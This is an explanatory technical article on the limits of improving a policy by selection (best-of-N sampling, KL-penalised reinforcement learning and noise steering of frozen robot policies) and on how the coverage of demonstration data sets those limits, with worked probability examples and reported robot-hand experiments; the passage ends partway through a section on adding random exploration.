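# The limits of improving a policy by selection, and how data coverage sets them

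## What selecting among a policy's own outputs can change

In machine learning, a policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives probabilities for the next action in a given situation. For a robot arm, the situation might be a camera image and the positions of the joints, and the action is the next movement. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the policy gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Running the policy means drawing from these probabilities repeatedly until the output is complete, such as one attempt at putting a cup on a shelf or one full answer to a question.

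Most such policies are first trained by imitation. Someone collects demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another policy doing the task, and trains the network to give high probability to the recorded actions. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. Language models start in much the same way, on a far larger scale, by learning to predict each next token in text that people wrote. Imitation reproduces mistakes as well as successes, so if the operators fumbled a third of their attempts, a policy that copies them faithfully will fumble too.

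Engineers want a policy that is better than a faithful clone, and much of what they do to get one is choosing among things their current policy already does. They run it many times and keep the good attempts, or they train it to repeat the attempts that worked. Selection is any method that changes how often a policy's existing outputs get used, without supplying new ones. The base policy is the policy before any selection, steering or further training. Elementary probability explains much of how far selection can improve on the base policy, and what it can do about a behaviour that the base policy almost never shows.

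### Drawing many outputs and keeping the best

The simplest kind of selection is best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the policy, scores them all with a verifier, and keeps the one with the highest score. Some verifiers are exact, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. Others are learned estimates of quality, which make mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that with an imperfect verifier, results can get worse as N grows. A perfect verifier is the most favorable assumption for selection, so it is the right one for finding the most that selection can achieve.

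Suppose that a single output succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent outputs all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. A perfect verifier finds a success whenever the batch contains one, so

probability that best-of-N succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) uses this expression to work out how many samples best-of-N needs. Averaged over a set of problems, the expression becomes pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A simpler but looser upper bound is Np, because the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

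| Chance that one output succeeds | Best of 50 | Best of 200 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 64% | 98% | 149 |
| 0.001 | 4.9% | 18% | about 3,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.005% | 0.02% | about 3 million |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

In the top row, selection makes a policy that fails 49 times out of 50 almost reliable, with no new data or training, provided that someone can run 200 attempts and tell which one worked. This is often easy for a language model, but harder for a robot that has to clean up between attempts. In the third row, the same 200 attempts barely help. When p is far below 1/N, the bound Np is nearly exact, so selection only multiplies a very small success rate by about N. The number of attempts needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/p. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives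 the general rule that seeing a success with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of log(1/δ)/p samples.

And if p is zero, it stays zero at every N.

### How far best-of-N moves a policy

The same argument works for any particular output, good or bad. Best-of-N can return an output only if it appears among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times the output's base probability. So best-of-N can increase an output's probability by at most a factor of N.

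Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact new probabilities. Line up all possible outputs from worst score to best, with no ties. The winner of N draws ranks at or below a given output exactly when all N draws do. The new probability of that output is therefore

(base probability of everything at or below it)^N − (base probability of everything strictly below it)^N.

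For the top output, with base probability p, this gives 1 − (1 − p)^N again. For the bottom output it gives p^N, since the worst output can only be selected if all N draws produce it. Selection can multiply an output's probability by at most N, but it can reduce it almost to zero. With N = 10, the worse half of the policy's outputs, measured by base probability, is selected only about 0.1% of the time. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) write the same distribution as the product of the base probability, a penalty of at most 1, and a correction between 1 and N. They observe that best-of-N puts more pressure on avoiding bad outputs than on finding excellent ones.

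A single number for how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Draw an output from the new policy, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. The answer is zero if the two policies agree everywhere. It is large if the new policy often does things that the old one rarely did, and infinite if the new policy ever does something to which the old one gave no probability at all. Under best-of-N the ratio never exceeds N, so the divergence cannot exceed log N. Beirami and colleagues prove the tighter bound

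KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. That comes to about 4.3 for N = 200 and 12.8 for N = 1,000,000. For comparison, turning a one-in-a-million behaviour into a certainty takes a divergence of at least log(1,000,000), which is about 13.8. The distance grows only with the logarithm of the budget.

Earlier papers had quoted this bound as an exact value. Beirami and colleagues disprove that with a policy that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 1/2^N, so as N grows the true divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing without limit. Once a policy gives its best output every time, further samples cannot improve it. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so unlikely that N draws almost never repeat, which is usually the case with long texts. The original proof assumes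 a finite number of possible outputs. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs, such as a robot's movements.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

Best-of-N has to pay for N outputs every time anyone uses it. Reinforcement learning (RL) moves the expense into training: it trains a policy on the rewards that its own attempts earn, so that later a single draw is likely to be good. People who train language models this way often add a penalty that keeps the policy near where it started, partly to preserve its other abilities. The trainer then looks for the policy that maximises

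average reward − β × (KL divergence from the base policy),

where β sets how much drifting costs. This problem has a known exact solution. The best policy gives each output y the probability

base probability of y × exp(reward of y / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this policy π* and substitute it into the objective. For any candidate policy, the objective rearranges to β log Z minus β times the candidate's divergence from π*. The first term does not depend on the candidate, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the candidate is π* itself.

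So the optimum is the base policy with each probability multiplied by a finite positive factor and then rescaled, which means that an output with zero probability under the base policy still has zero probability. The penalty also rules out such outputs, because a policy that gives them any probability has infinite divergence from the base policy and so an infinitely bad score. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N is itself an exact solution to the penalised problem when β is 1/(N − 1) and the reward for an output y is, up to a small correction, the logarithm of the share of base outputs that y matches or beats.

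*Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) proves a version of this result for robot learning, where a policy's actions are reweighted by their estimated value. If the weights never fall as value rises, the reweighted policy's average value cannot be lower than the original's. The paper also proves that reweighting gives no probability to actions the original policy would never take. The first result depends on the value estimates being right, but the second holds even if they are wrong.

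*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small worked example. A base policy gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and a right one 10% of the time. If β is set so that the right answer's probability is multiplied by 9 and the wrong answer's by 1, both products are 0.9, and each answer has probability 0.5 after rescaling. But the same factor of 9 raises a one-in-a-million answer only to nine in a million. Raising it to 0.5 takes a factor of about a million, or a β of roughly 0.07.

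The formula allows such a factor, and here the exact optimum gives successes more probability than best-of-200 does. But that optimum is hard to reach, because a real training run can only reweight the outputs it has sampled. If none of them succeeded, there is no success to make more likely. Shu and colleagues analyse the case where a trainer samples N outputs once, stores them with their scores, and fits a policy to the weighted collection. With probability (1 − p)^N, the collection contains no success, and more passes over the stored outputs cannot add one. Their solution is to sample again from the improved policy and repeat the process.

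Applying best-of-N to the outputs of best-of-N is equivalent to applying best-of-N² to the original policy, as Sessa and colleagues point out. Twenty rounds of best-of-2 would therefore equal best-of-1,048,576 if the policy learned each round perfectly, but that is a demanding condition. Even the early rounds produce something worth learning if the verifier can rank one failed attempt above another. But if it only reports pass or fail, and one attempt in a million passes, nearly every comparison is between two failures with the same score.

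### Why "cannot" is usually a matter of quantity

A policy's support in a given situation is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Best-of-N and the penalised RL optimum both stay within the base policy's support, but for a language model this excludes almost nothing. The network ends in a softmax, which turns token scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Exponentials of finite numbers are never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every finite sequence of tokens. Even an untrained network has some probability of writing a correct proof of any theorem whose proof fits within its length limit.

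*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that literal support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability, is usually the wrong distinction because it includes outputs too unlikely to ever be sampled. Effective support includes only the outputs likely enough to appear within a practical sampling budget. Wu and colleagues measure this by checking whether the probability of a correct answer clears a chosen threshold, and they note that n samples will rarely reveal successes whose probability is far below 1/n. Effective support has no sharp boundary. It widens when computing gets cheaper and narrows quickly as tasks get longer. For example, an output that needs twenty steps in a row to go right, each with an even chance, has a probability of about one in a million.

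This also means that testing can almost never prove that a model cannot solve a problem. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model gets a question wrong in all 8,192 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. A rate that low makes success very unlikely within 100 attempts, but the model might still succeed within a million. A claim that a model cannot solve a problem therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

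A policy can give some outputs a probability of exactly zero. Many text generators do this by dropping the least likely tokens before sampling. Fitting a model to limited data can also produce zeros. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that estimates how often a yes-or-no event happens. If the event is so rare that the data contain no instance of it, the best-fitting estimate is exactly zero. The paper is mainly about coverage, which is how much probability a policy gives to the good behaviours a task needs, and it proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

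In robotics, it can be hard to tell whether a controller never succeeds because it gives the necessary actions zero probability or because it is too incompetent. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) trained controllers by behavioural cloning, froze them, and redirected them by multiplying their probabilities with those of a second network that had information about a new goal. When the list of possible actions is finite, an action with zero probability under the frozen controller still has zero probability after the multiplication. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, the cloned controller solved no episodes, and neither did any combination of it with the second network. This controller failed because it was far too incompetent to build on, even though it described its movements with a bell curve, which strictly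 speaking excludes no movement.

This arithmetic applies to whole outputs from a policy whose probabilities are fixed, and some methods don't meet those conditions. Selecting at each step can build a sequence that the base policy would almost never produce in a single attempt. If a sequence has twenty steps, each with an even chance of success, a few tries at each step take far less work than a million tries at the full sequence. Updating a network's weights on one problem can change its behaviour on others, so a success on one problem can raise p on another. Adding to an output, such as by applying a correction to a robot's motor command, can produce a movement that the base policy would never have made.

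### Three meanings of "exceeding the data"

Claims that a policy has gone beyond its training data are common, and people mean at least three different things by them.

The mildest improvement is that the policy does better on average than the demonstrators did, and selection alone is enough for that. If 2% of the recorded attempts succeeded and the cloned policy succeeds equally often, best-of-50 sampling with a perfect verifier raises the success rate to 64%. Every one of those successes may look just like a recorded one.

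A stronger claim is that the policy does better than any single demonstrator or demonstration. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define "transcendence" as a higher average reward than the best individual source achieves on the same test. They invented a set of facts, simulated experts who each had only some of them right, with errors scattered at random, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had just 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers in proportion to their probabilities, it did only about as well as one expert. Taking the most probable answer works like a vote. The experts agree on the right answer more than on any particular wrong one, so the right answer is the most probable even though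 most of the training text is false. This is purely selection, since the model could already output that answer, and it needs no verifier. It does need the experts' errors to be independent, because a misconception they share would become the model's most probable answer.

Robot and game-playing policies have also outperformed their best demonstrators. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) estimated how skilled each demonstrator was in different parts of a task, so that the policy could learn from each one's strengths. The resulting policy could outperform even the best of them. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) compares its policy with the best single demonstration, which is harder to beat because it may be a demonstrator's lucky run. Its method uses a ranking of demonstrations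 to infer what the task rewards, and it beat the best demonstration in 8 of 9 simulated locomotion tasks and Atari games. The paper argues that imitation usually falls short of this because most methods either copy the demonstrator directly or infer a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly perfect.

The strongest claim is that the policy shows a behaviour that no recording contains. Abreu and colleagues use invented facts to describe how this can happen. Suppose one expert has written where a person works and another has written which city that employer is in. No expert can say which city the person works in, but a model that has stored both facts as reusable parts may be able to join them, particularly if joining parts is simpler than memorising every combination.

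Selection is limited to what the base policy produces, which can include behavior that no recording contains. The recordings affect this limit only through what the policy learns from them. For example, a cloned robot policy may well grasp a cup from an angle halfway between two recorded angles on its first try, and selection can then make that grasp routine. But if nobody in the recordings ever dropped the cup, the policy may never pick it up off the floor, which would leave no successful attempts to select.

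## A robot hand trained with and without retry and play data

If a robot's training data never shows anyone dropping an object, one remedy is to record some drops and recoveries, even though they are clumsier examples. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real robot hand in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. They trained one policy to pick up a cube from 110 clean demonstrations, and another from 70 clean demonstrations and 40 retries, in which the operator missed, dropped or disturbed the cube and then recovered it. Initially, the policy trained with retries performed no better than the other. The researchers then improved both with a method that mostly selects among actions a policy can already produce. Afterward, the policy trained only on clean demonstrations reached 40% success, and the one trained with retries reached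 100%.

The method, SCORE, is built on a technique called noise steering.

### Choosing the noise that a frozen policy turns into movement

SCORE starts from a flow policy, a network that turns random numbers into actions. To train one, the computer takes a recorded action and a list of random numbers of the same length, called the noise. It picks a random point on the straight line between the two and trains the network to predict the direction from the noise to the action, given that point and the robot's current observations. To run the policy, the computer draws fresh noise and repeatedly moves it a little in the direction the network predicts. After five such steps in SCORE, the noise has become target positions for the 23 joints of the arm and hand over the next 16 time steps. The robot carries out only the first time step before it observes the scene again and replans.

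All the randomness comes from the noise drawn at the start, so in a given situation the same noise always produces the same action. Suppose that half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The network will turn some noise into a left-hand route and some into a right-hand one, so anyone who controls the noise can choose the route without changing the network. This is an example of steering, which means changing what a policy does by controlling its inputs or its sampling while its weights stay fixed.

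*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a practical method called DSRL, which works for flow policies and the closely related diffusion policies. DSRL freezes the base policy and trains a second, much smaller network to choose the noise. The training algorithm treats the frozen policy as part of the robot. The small network supplies noise, the robot moves, and a reward follows if the task succeeds. Standard RL then trains the network to choose noise that leads to success more often. The trainer only has to supply noise and see the resulting action, so the method would work even on a policy whose weights are secret.

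On a real arm, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a policy on 10 demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 practice episodes of steering, it succeeded in 9 of 10, while a leading RL method that used the same demonstrations without a frozen policy scored 0 of 10. They also steered π0, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters. Its successes rose from 5 to 18 of 20 attempts at turning on a toaster after 80 practice episodes, and from 15 to 19 of 20 at putting a spoon on a plate after 65. The spoon result could be luck, since a gap that large would appear almost a fifth of the time if steering made no difference, but the gains on the cube and toaster tasks are too large to put down to luck.

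Noise steering is a form of selection, but it can move a policy much further than best-of-N. Best-of-N can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of N, whereas a steering network that always supplies the noise for one action makes that action certain, however rare it was in the frozen policy. Noise steering also selects at every time step rather than once per attempt. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) reports a measurable sign of this selection. Its steered policies produced less varied actions than the frozen policy did, because training concentrated on the more valuable parts of the noise.

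Steering has no sharp boundary on what it can reach. The noise usually comes from a bell curve, which has no cutoff, so in principle any list of numbers could come up. But the network has trained almost entirely on typical noise and responds unreliably to extreme noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore keep each noise value within a fixed range. When the robot learns by practising, the limit is usually between 1 and 3 in either direction.

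In *ReFORM*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) trained the base policy on noise drawn from inside a ball, and proved that steering with noise from the same ball never leaves the base policy's support. When they switched to an unbounded bell curve, their method learned nothing. The guarantee is relative to the base policy, which was cloned from demonstrations, so steering can still choose a bad action that no demonstrator took if the base policy sometimes produces it.

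Some policies tolerate unusual noise much better than others. Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRN* that one large model failed when its noise was more than 5% larger or smaller than normal, while another still worked with noise a tenth of the normal size. The first model takes in more than 500,000 noise values for the video it predicts alongside its actions. That is too many to set one by one, so the steering network sets only how to combine a few fixed, random patterns. If a share p of all noise would improve on the base policy in some situation, the probability that no combination of r patterns does so is at most (1 − p)^r, which is the probability that r independent draws all fail to. Steering three large models this way raised success by an average of 26 percentage points across ten pairings of model and task.

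### Staying close to the data or staying within it

The robots in Wagenmaker and colleagues' physical experiments practised in the real world. SCORE moves the practice into simulation, where thousands of copies of the robot can run at once without breaking anything. But no simulator is exact, and a policy trained in one can come to depend on the simulator's errors.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an arm that has to reach a lightbulb. In the real world, a barrier blocks the direct path, but the simulator leaves it out. The base policy learned from real demonstrations, so it goes around the barrier, but it is slow and sometimes misses the bulb. If RL improves this policy in simulation without any constraint, the arm learns to go straight down, which is the fastest route in the simulator but makes the arm hit the barrier in the real world.

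A common remedy is a distribution constraint, such as the KL penalty in the previous section, which limits how far the policy's distribution of behaviour can move from the base policy's. In the lightbulb example, the arm would correct some of its near misses but keep the slow detours, because abandoning them would change the distribution too much. Its small deviations could also cause new failures. A support constraint rules out only actions that the base policy would never take, and doesn't limit how often the policy uses the rest. The arm can then always take the base policy's fastest route and finish with a precise approach from a different route, but it cannot go through the barrier, because the base policy never does.

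Yu and colleagues prove that the difference can matter, using a policy whose action is a single number. The base policy draws this number from a bell curve centred on zero, and only actions of at least a* earn a reward. Their distribution constraint limits the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If this distance can be at most ε, the new policy's average action cannot exceed ε. A policy that always earns the reward has an average action of at least a*, so if ε is smaller than a*, no permitted policy can succeed every time, even though the base policy has some chance of producing any successful action.

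The base policy in this example is a bell curve, which gives every action some probability, so a support constraint taken literally excludes nothing. On a real robot, the protection comes from the frozen network, which turns typical noise into sensible movements.

A finite limit on the KL divergence also keeps a policy within the base policy's support, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it may exclude good policies within that support. A limit on the Wasserstein distance, however small, can allow actions outside the support.

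Yu and colleagues also prove that, among policies within the support, the best one in simulation is also the best in reality, but only under two strong assumptions. Workable policies must rank in the same order in the simulator as in the real world, and reweighting the base policy's actions must never lead to a situation that is impossible in reality. The second assumption could fail even if each action is normal, because a long run of rare choices can take a robot somewhere that no demonstration went.

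### Eight tasks on a real hand

Yu and colleagues mounted a multi-fingered hand on a robot arm and chose eight tasks. For each task, an operator wearing a headset controlled the robot by moving their own arm and fingers, and recorded 90 to 170 demonstrations. The researchers scanned the objects to build a simulated copy of the scene, and trained the steering network in it with a reward for success and small penalties for fast or jerky movement. They then ran the steering network and the frozen policy together on the real robot, with no further training.

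Full SCORE does more than steer the noise. It also adds a small learned correction to each action after the frozen policy has produced it, a combination that comes from Su, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *RFS*. Yu and colleagues tested the two parts separately as well as together. These are the success rates on the real robot:

| Task | Trials | Base policy | Correction only | Noise steering only | Both (full SCORE) |
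|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle | 24 | 92% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 47% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Pinch a cube | 20 | 30% | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| Screw in a lightbulb | 8 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Place a plate in a rack | 20 | 50% | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| Pick up a credit card | 10 | 10% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pour a ball into a cup | 9 | 11% | 0% | 67% | 89% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 15 | 13% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
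| Average of the tasks | | 37.8% | 59.5% | 79.2% | 89.9% |

Each task had only 8 to 24 trials, so the individual success rates are rough. Eight successes in 8 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. Some of the real tests were also narrower than the simulated ones. The credit card, for example, always started in the same position. But the overall improvement is clear. Across all tasks, the base policies succeeded in 53 of 121 trials and full SCORE succeeded in 110.

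The correction-only version was the best of the three rival methods. Yu and colleagues treat it as a distribution constraint because a bounded correction can change each action only slightly. It did well when the base policy's strategy was roughly right, as with the cup, but it could not fix a poor strategy and failed all nine attempts at pouring. It completed tasks only 19% faster than the base policy on average, compared with 37% for full SCORE, which could switch to the base policy's faster ways of doing the task.

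FPO, an RL method that changes the base policy's weights without constraint, had an average success rate of 62% in simulation but only 18% on the real hand, less than half that of the base policy. When pushing the ball, the hand struck the table hard and trapped the ball in a way that worked only with the simulator's physics. With the lightbulb, it twisted so forcefully that it pulled the stand off the table. On the project's web page, Yu and colleagues report that grasps like these eventually broke one of the robot's fingers.

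The third competing method, RialTo, penalises a policy for departing from the demonstrations. It averaged 62% in simulation and 27% on real robots. Yu and colleagues tried five penalty strengths on the cube task. With the weakest, the policy collapsed even in simulation, and the next weakest produced dangerous movements. The strongest preserved the base policy's mistakes. The best setting reached 60% on the real robot, twice the base policy's rate but well below SCORE's 100%. RialTo also differs from SCORE in its networks and training stages, so the type of constraint may not explain the whole gap.

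The simulation results also show that a near-zero success rate over whole attempts is a poor guide to what steering can achieve by choosing individual steps. Yu and colleagues made the simulated tasks deliberately hard by randomly changing the objects' size, weight, friction and position. The base policies succeeded 1.8% of the time on average, and on four tasks their success rate was 0.0% to one decimal place across 4,096 simulated environments. That is at most two successes per task, so choosing the best of 200 complete attempts would succeed no more than about 10% of the time. On two of those four tasks, the bottle and the lightbulb, noise steering alone reached 94.5% and 99.9%. Much of this improvement probably came from choosing at every step and from the amount of practice, which ran to tens of millions of simulated steps between evaluations.

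Only the noise-steering version obeys the strict support constraint, and it averaged 79.2%. The correction in full SCORE can produce an action that the frozen policy would not produce from any typical noise. Yu and colleagues call this a soft constraint. They argue that it remains safe if the corrections are small and the demonstrations left enough margin for error that slightly different actions would also have been feasible.

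In six simulated tasks with about 400 demonstrations each, Su and colleagues measured average success rates of 25% for the base policy, 48% with noise steering, and 86% with noise steering plus a correction. The difference was greatest in stacking, which demands precision. The base policy succeeded in 6% of attempts, noise steering in 14%, and the combination in 95%. They attribute the lower success of noise steering alone to its dependence on the demonstrations, which leaves it unable to adapt when the robot gets into unfamiliar situations.

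### Changing what the recordings contain

Yu and colleagues used full SCORE to test how the training data affects steering, so their experiments measure what a policy can reach with small corrections, not the strict limit of its support.

The retry experiment is the best controlled, because both datasets contain 110 demonstrations and 70 of them are the same. If Yu and colleagues ran their usual 20 trials for the cube, the policies succeeded 8 and 20 times, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. But they describe only one base policy for each dataset, and networks trained on the same data can turn out differently. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the gap comes from the retries.

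The most natural explanation is that the clean demonstrations never show the hand beside a cube it has just missed, so a policy trained on them may have no noise that produces a sensible second attempt. The policy trained with retry and play data has such noise, but without steering it rarely uses that noise at the right moment, so its success rate does not rise until the steering network learns when to supply it. The simulator also moved the cube at random after the hand touched it, which gave the steering network chances to practise recovering.

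Recoveries may explain only part of the 60-point gap. When Yu and colleagues removed these artificial disturbances from training, real-world success fell only from 100% to 95%, which they attribute to the robot solving most trials with its first grasp. If so, second attempts during the test can hardly account for the gap by themselves. The retry recordings also show the hand approaching from more positions, with the cube in more places, which may have improved first grasps. They could also have made success easier to find during simulated practice. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

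Yu and colleagues trained cube policies on different numbers of demonstrations. More data improved the base policy only modestly, while the steered policy improved sharply and reached 100% with 100 demonstrations. Quantity alone does not seem to explain this, because 110 clean demonstrations had given only 40%. A likely reason is that the standard cube dataset of 100 demonstrations includes misses and drops followed by retries, according to the appendix, which does not give their number. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the kind of data added, so the experiment cannot show how much clean data alone would achieve.

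Yu and colleagues also tried play data, or recordings of undirected interaction that need not complete any task. They trained one policy on 40 demonstrations from the right side of the workspace. For another, they added 10 interactions on the left side, in which the arm moved towards the object but never grasped it. The base policy again did no better, but success with steering rose from 30% to 64%. They do not give the number of trials, and the second policy had slightly more training data.

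Ten recordings without a successful grasp could hardly teach grasping, but they could teach the policy to move to the left side, where it could use the grasps it had learned on the right. A successful grasp on the left would then be a behaviour that no recording contains, which is the strongest kind of improvement in the previous section. The steered policy would have reached it by selecting among parts that the base policy had already learned, with small corrections.

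### Steering towards a new object or a changed scene

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a policy trained on one object could learn to handle a different one. The bottle policy had not been trained on carrots, which are much thinner and need a precise pinch. It succeeded with a carrot 22% of the time after being steered for bottles, but the same base policy reached 67% when steered in a simulation with a carrot. They think that the bottle policy occasionally pinches the neck of a bottle, and that steering can make this movement routine. The policy for grasping cups from the side does not pinch, and steering it towards the carrot failed.

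A support limit predicts the contrast between bottle and cup, but the evidence is thin. Yu and colleagues do not state how many trials they ran, and nine is the smallest number that would give both 22% and 67% (two and six successes). With those counts, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. They also do not report how often each base policy pinched before steering, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

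A change in the surroundings can be as hard for a policy as a new object. When the researchers placed two extra cubes near the bottle, the base policy's success rate fell to zero, and the policy they had steered for bottles also failed. Steering again with the cubes present in simulation raised the success rate to 56%, but only when the bottle was on one side of the workspace.

Yu and colleagues suspect that the base policy cannot tell the objects apart. This is hard to fix in SCORE because the steering network shares the base policy's frozen layers for processing the cloud of points from a depth camera. If those layers give similar outputs for a bottle and a cube, the steering network has little information for choosing the right noise. It may then be unable to select a suitable grasp even if one is within the base policy's support.

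Yu and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they trained one base policy on all the demonstrations for the cube, the bottle and the credit card. Without steering, this policy did worse than the specialised ones. It succeeded with the bottle 60% of the time, compared with 90% for the bottle policy, and it sometimes tried to pick up one object with a grasp meant for another. Steering removed nearly all of this disadvantage, with success rates of 100% for the bottle and the cube and 75% for the card.

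The combined policy did best when the cube started in places that the cube demonstrations did not cover. Yu and colleagues varied the cube's starting position across the wider area they normally used for the bottle. Steering raised the cube policy's success rate from 10% to 55% and the combined policy's from 10% to 95%. In some of the successful trials, the robot reached distant cubes with movements from the bottle task, or slid the cube as it would a credit card. But the combined policy's steering network had also practised with bottles across the wider area, so the broader demonstrations may not be the only reason it did better.

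### When more varied data does not help

Wagenmaker and colleagues had already tested how the demonstrators' skill affects steering. They used a standard simulated task, picking up a can, which has separate recordings from experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators, and trained a base policy on each set. The three policies' success rates differed considerably before steering but were about equal afterward. The policy trained on the inexperienced operators' data took longer to reach that rate, and even after steering it took slightly longer to finish the task.

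In both this experiment and the retry experiment, the base policy's success rate poorly predicted how well the steered policy would perform. Two policies with similar success rates performed very differently after steering in the retry experiment, while policies with different success rates performed similarly after steering in this one.

But Wagenmaker and colleagues also trained a policy on all three sets together, and this did not improve the steered result. They had thought it might, since the combined data shows more ways of doing the task. Each set may already have contained enough for the steered policy to succeed nearly every time, so the extra variety did not help. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the additional recordings supplied something the original ones lacked, such as movement on the left side of the workspace.

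Variety did help in a separate test with a different steering method. *PrefPI* (2026) compares two policies, each trained on 100 computer-generated demonstrations, one set more varied than the other. The method pushes a policy towards behaviour that is rare in its data, and the test measured how far each policy could go in that direction. The policy trained on more varied data reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time, while the other reached only about 20 cm and its success rate dropped to roughly 50%.

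Wagenmaker and colleagues warn that if a policy is trained on very narrow data, steering may have too few behaviours to choose from. They also say they have no clear way to predict how much a given policy can improve. Counting the behaviours in the recordings would not reliably predict this either, because a cloned policy can fail to learn actions that its demonstrators rarely used.

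## Why imitation can lose actions its demonstrator used

Suppose someone showing a robot how to pick up a cup usually grasps the rim, but one time in twenty grasps the handle. If they record 20 demonstrations, the chance that none shows the handle is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In that case, a policy that copies the recordings exactly will never grasp the handle. If the handle is the better grasp, practice with this policy will never reveal that, because the policy never tries it.

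*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyses this loss of actions and proposes a training method that avoids much of it. Wagenmaker also led the work on DSRL, the noise-steering method in the previous section, but the aim here is to train a base policy that gives any later method more actions to select from.

### What a rare action costs to find

Wagenmaker and colleagues define a property called demonstrator action coverage. A policy has it with parameter γ (gamma) if, in every situation and for every action,

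policy's probability of the action ≥ γ × demonstrator's probability of the action.

If γ is 1, the policy matches the demonstrator exactly. If the demonstrator grasps the handle in 5% of attempts, a policy with γ = 0.1 may grasp it in only 0.5%. The average wait to see a grasp would then rise from 20 attempts to 200. In general, finding one of the demonstrator's actions takes up to 1/γ times as many samples from the policy as from the demonstrator.

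The definition concerns single actions, but reductions in their probability can multiply over a sequence. If a task needs five rare actions in a row and the policy takes each of them a tenth as often as the demonstrator, it completes the sequence 100,000 times less often. Good coverage doesn't guarantee that RL will work, and it doesn't provide actions better than any the demonstrator uses. But without good coverage, an improved policy cannot even match the demonstrator in some tasks.

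### A proof that practice may not help

The theory assumes a finite list of situations and a finite list of actions, and that nothing learned in one situation carries over to another. The cloned policy then takes each action with a probability equal to the number of times the demonstrator was recorded taking it in that situation, divided by the number of recorded visits to that situation. If a situation has no recorded visits, the policy chooses at random.

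This method is close to the best possible if only the policy's performance before any practice matters. With T recordings of a task that has S situations and H steps, the policy's average reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about H²S log T / T, ignoring constant factors. An earlier proof showed that no method can guarantee a much smaller shortfall from recordings without reward information.

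Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a cloned policy can be impossible to improve. Their example amounts to a choice among three buttons. The demonstrator presses the first button 95% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, though the proof allows other values. One of the two rare buttons earns a reward of 1, and the other buttons earn nothing. A set of 20 recordings has a 36% chance of showing only the first button. When that happens, the cloned policy always presses the first button and earns nothing, while the demonstrator averages 0.025.

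During practice, the policy presses the first button and gets no reward, whichever rare button is the rewarded one. A learner that sees only these attempts can work out that the first button is useless, but it has no evidence about which of the others to press. Whatever rule it uses to guess, it will miss half the available reward on average in at least one of the two cases, even after a billion attempts.

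The longer the task, the more likely the recordings are to miss an action the demonstrator sometimes uses. If a task has ten separate situations like the one with the cup, and each recording passes through all ten, there is only about a 1% chance that 20 recordings will include the 5% action at least once for every situation.

The proof applies to learners that practise using only the cloned policy's own actions. A learner that occasionally pressed a random button would soon find the reward. A neural network also applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so on a real robot the missing grasp is probably extremely rare rather than impossible.

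### Why random noise everywhere is an expensive repair

The obvious fix is to replace the policy's action with a random one a fraction α of the time. If there are A possible actions, each then has a probability of at least α/A in every situation.

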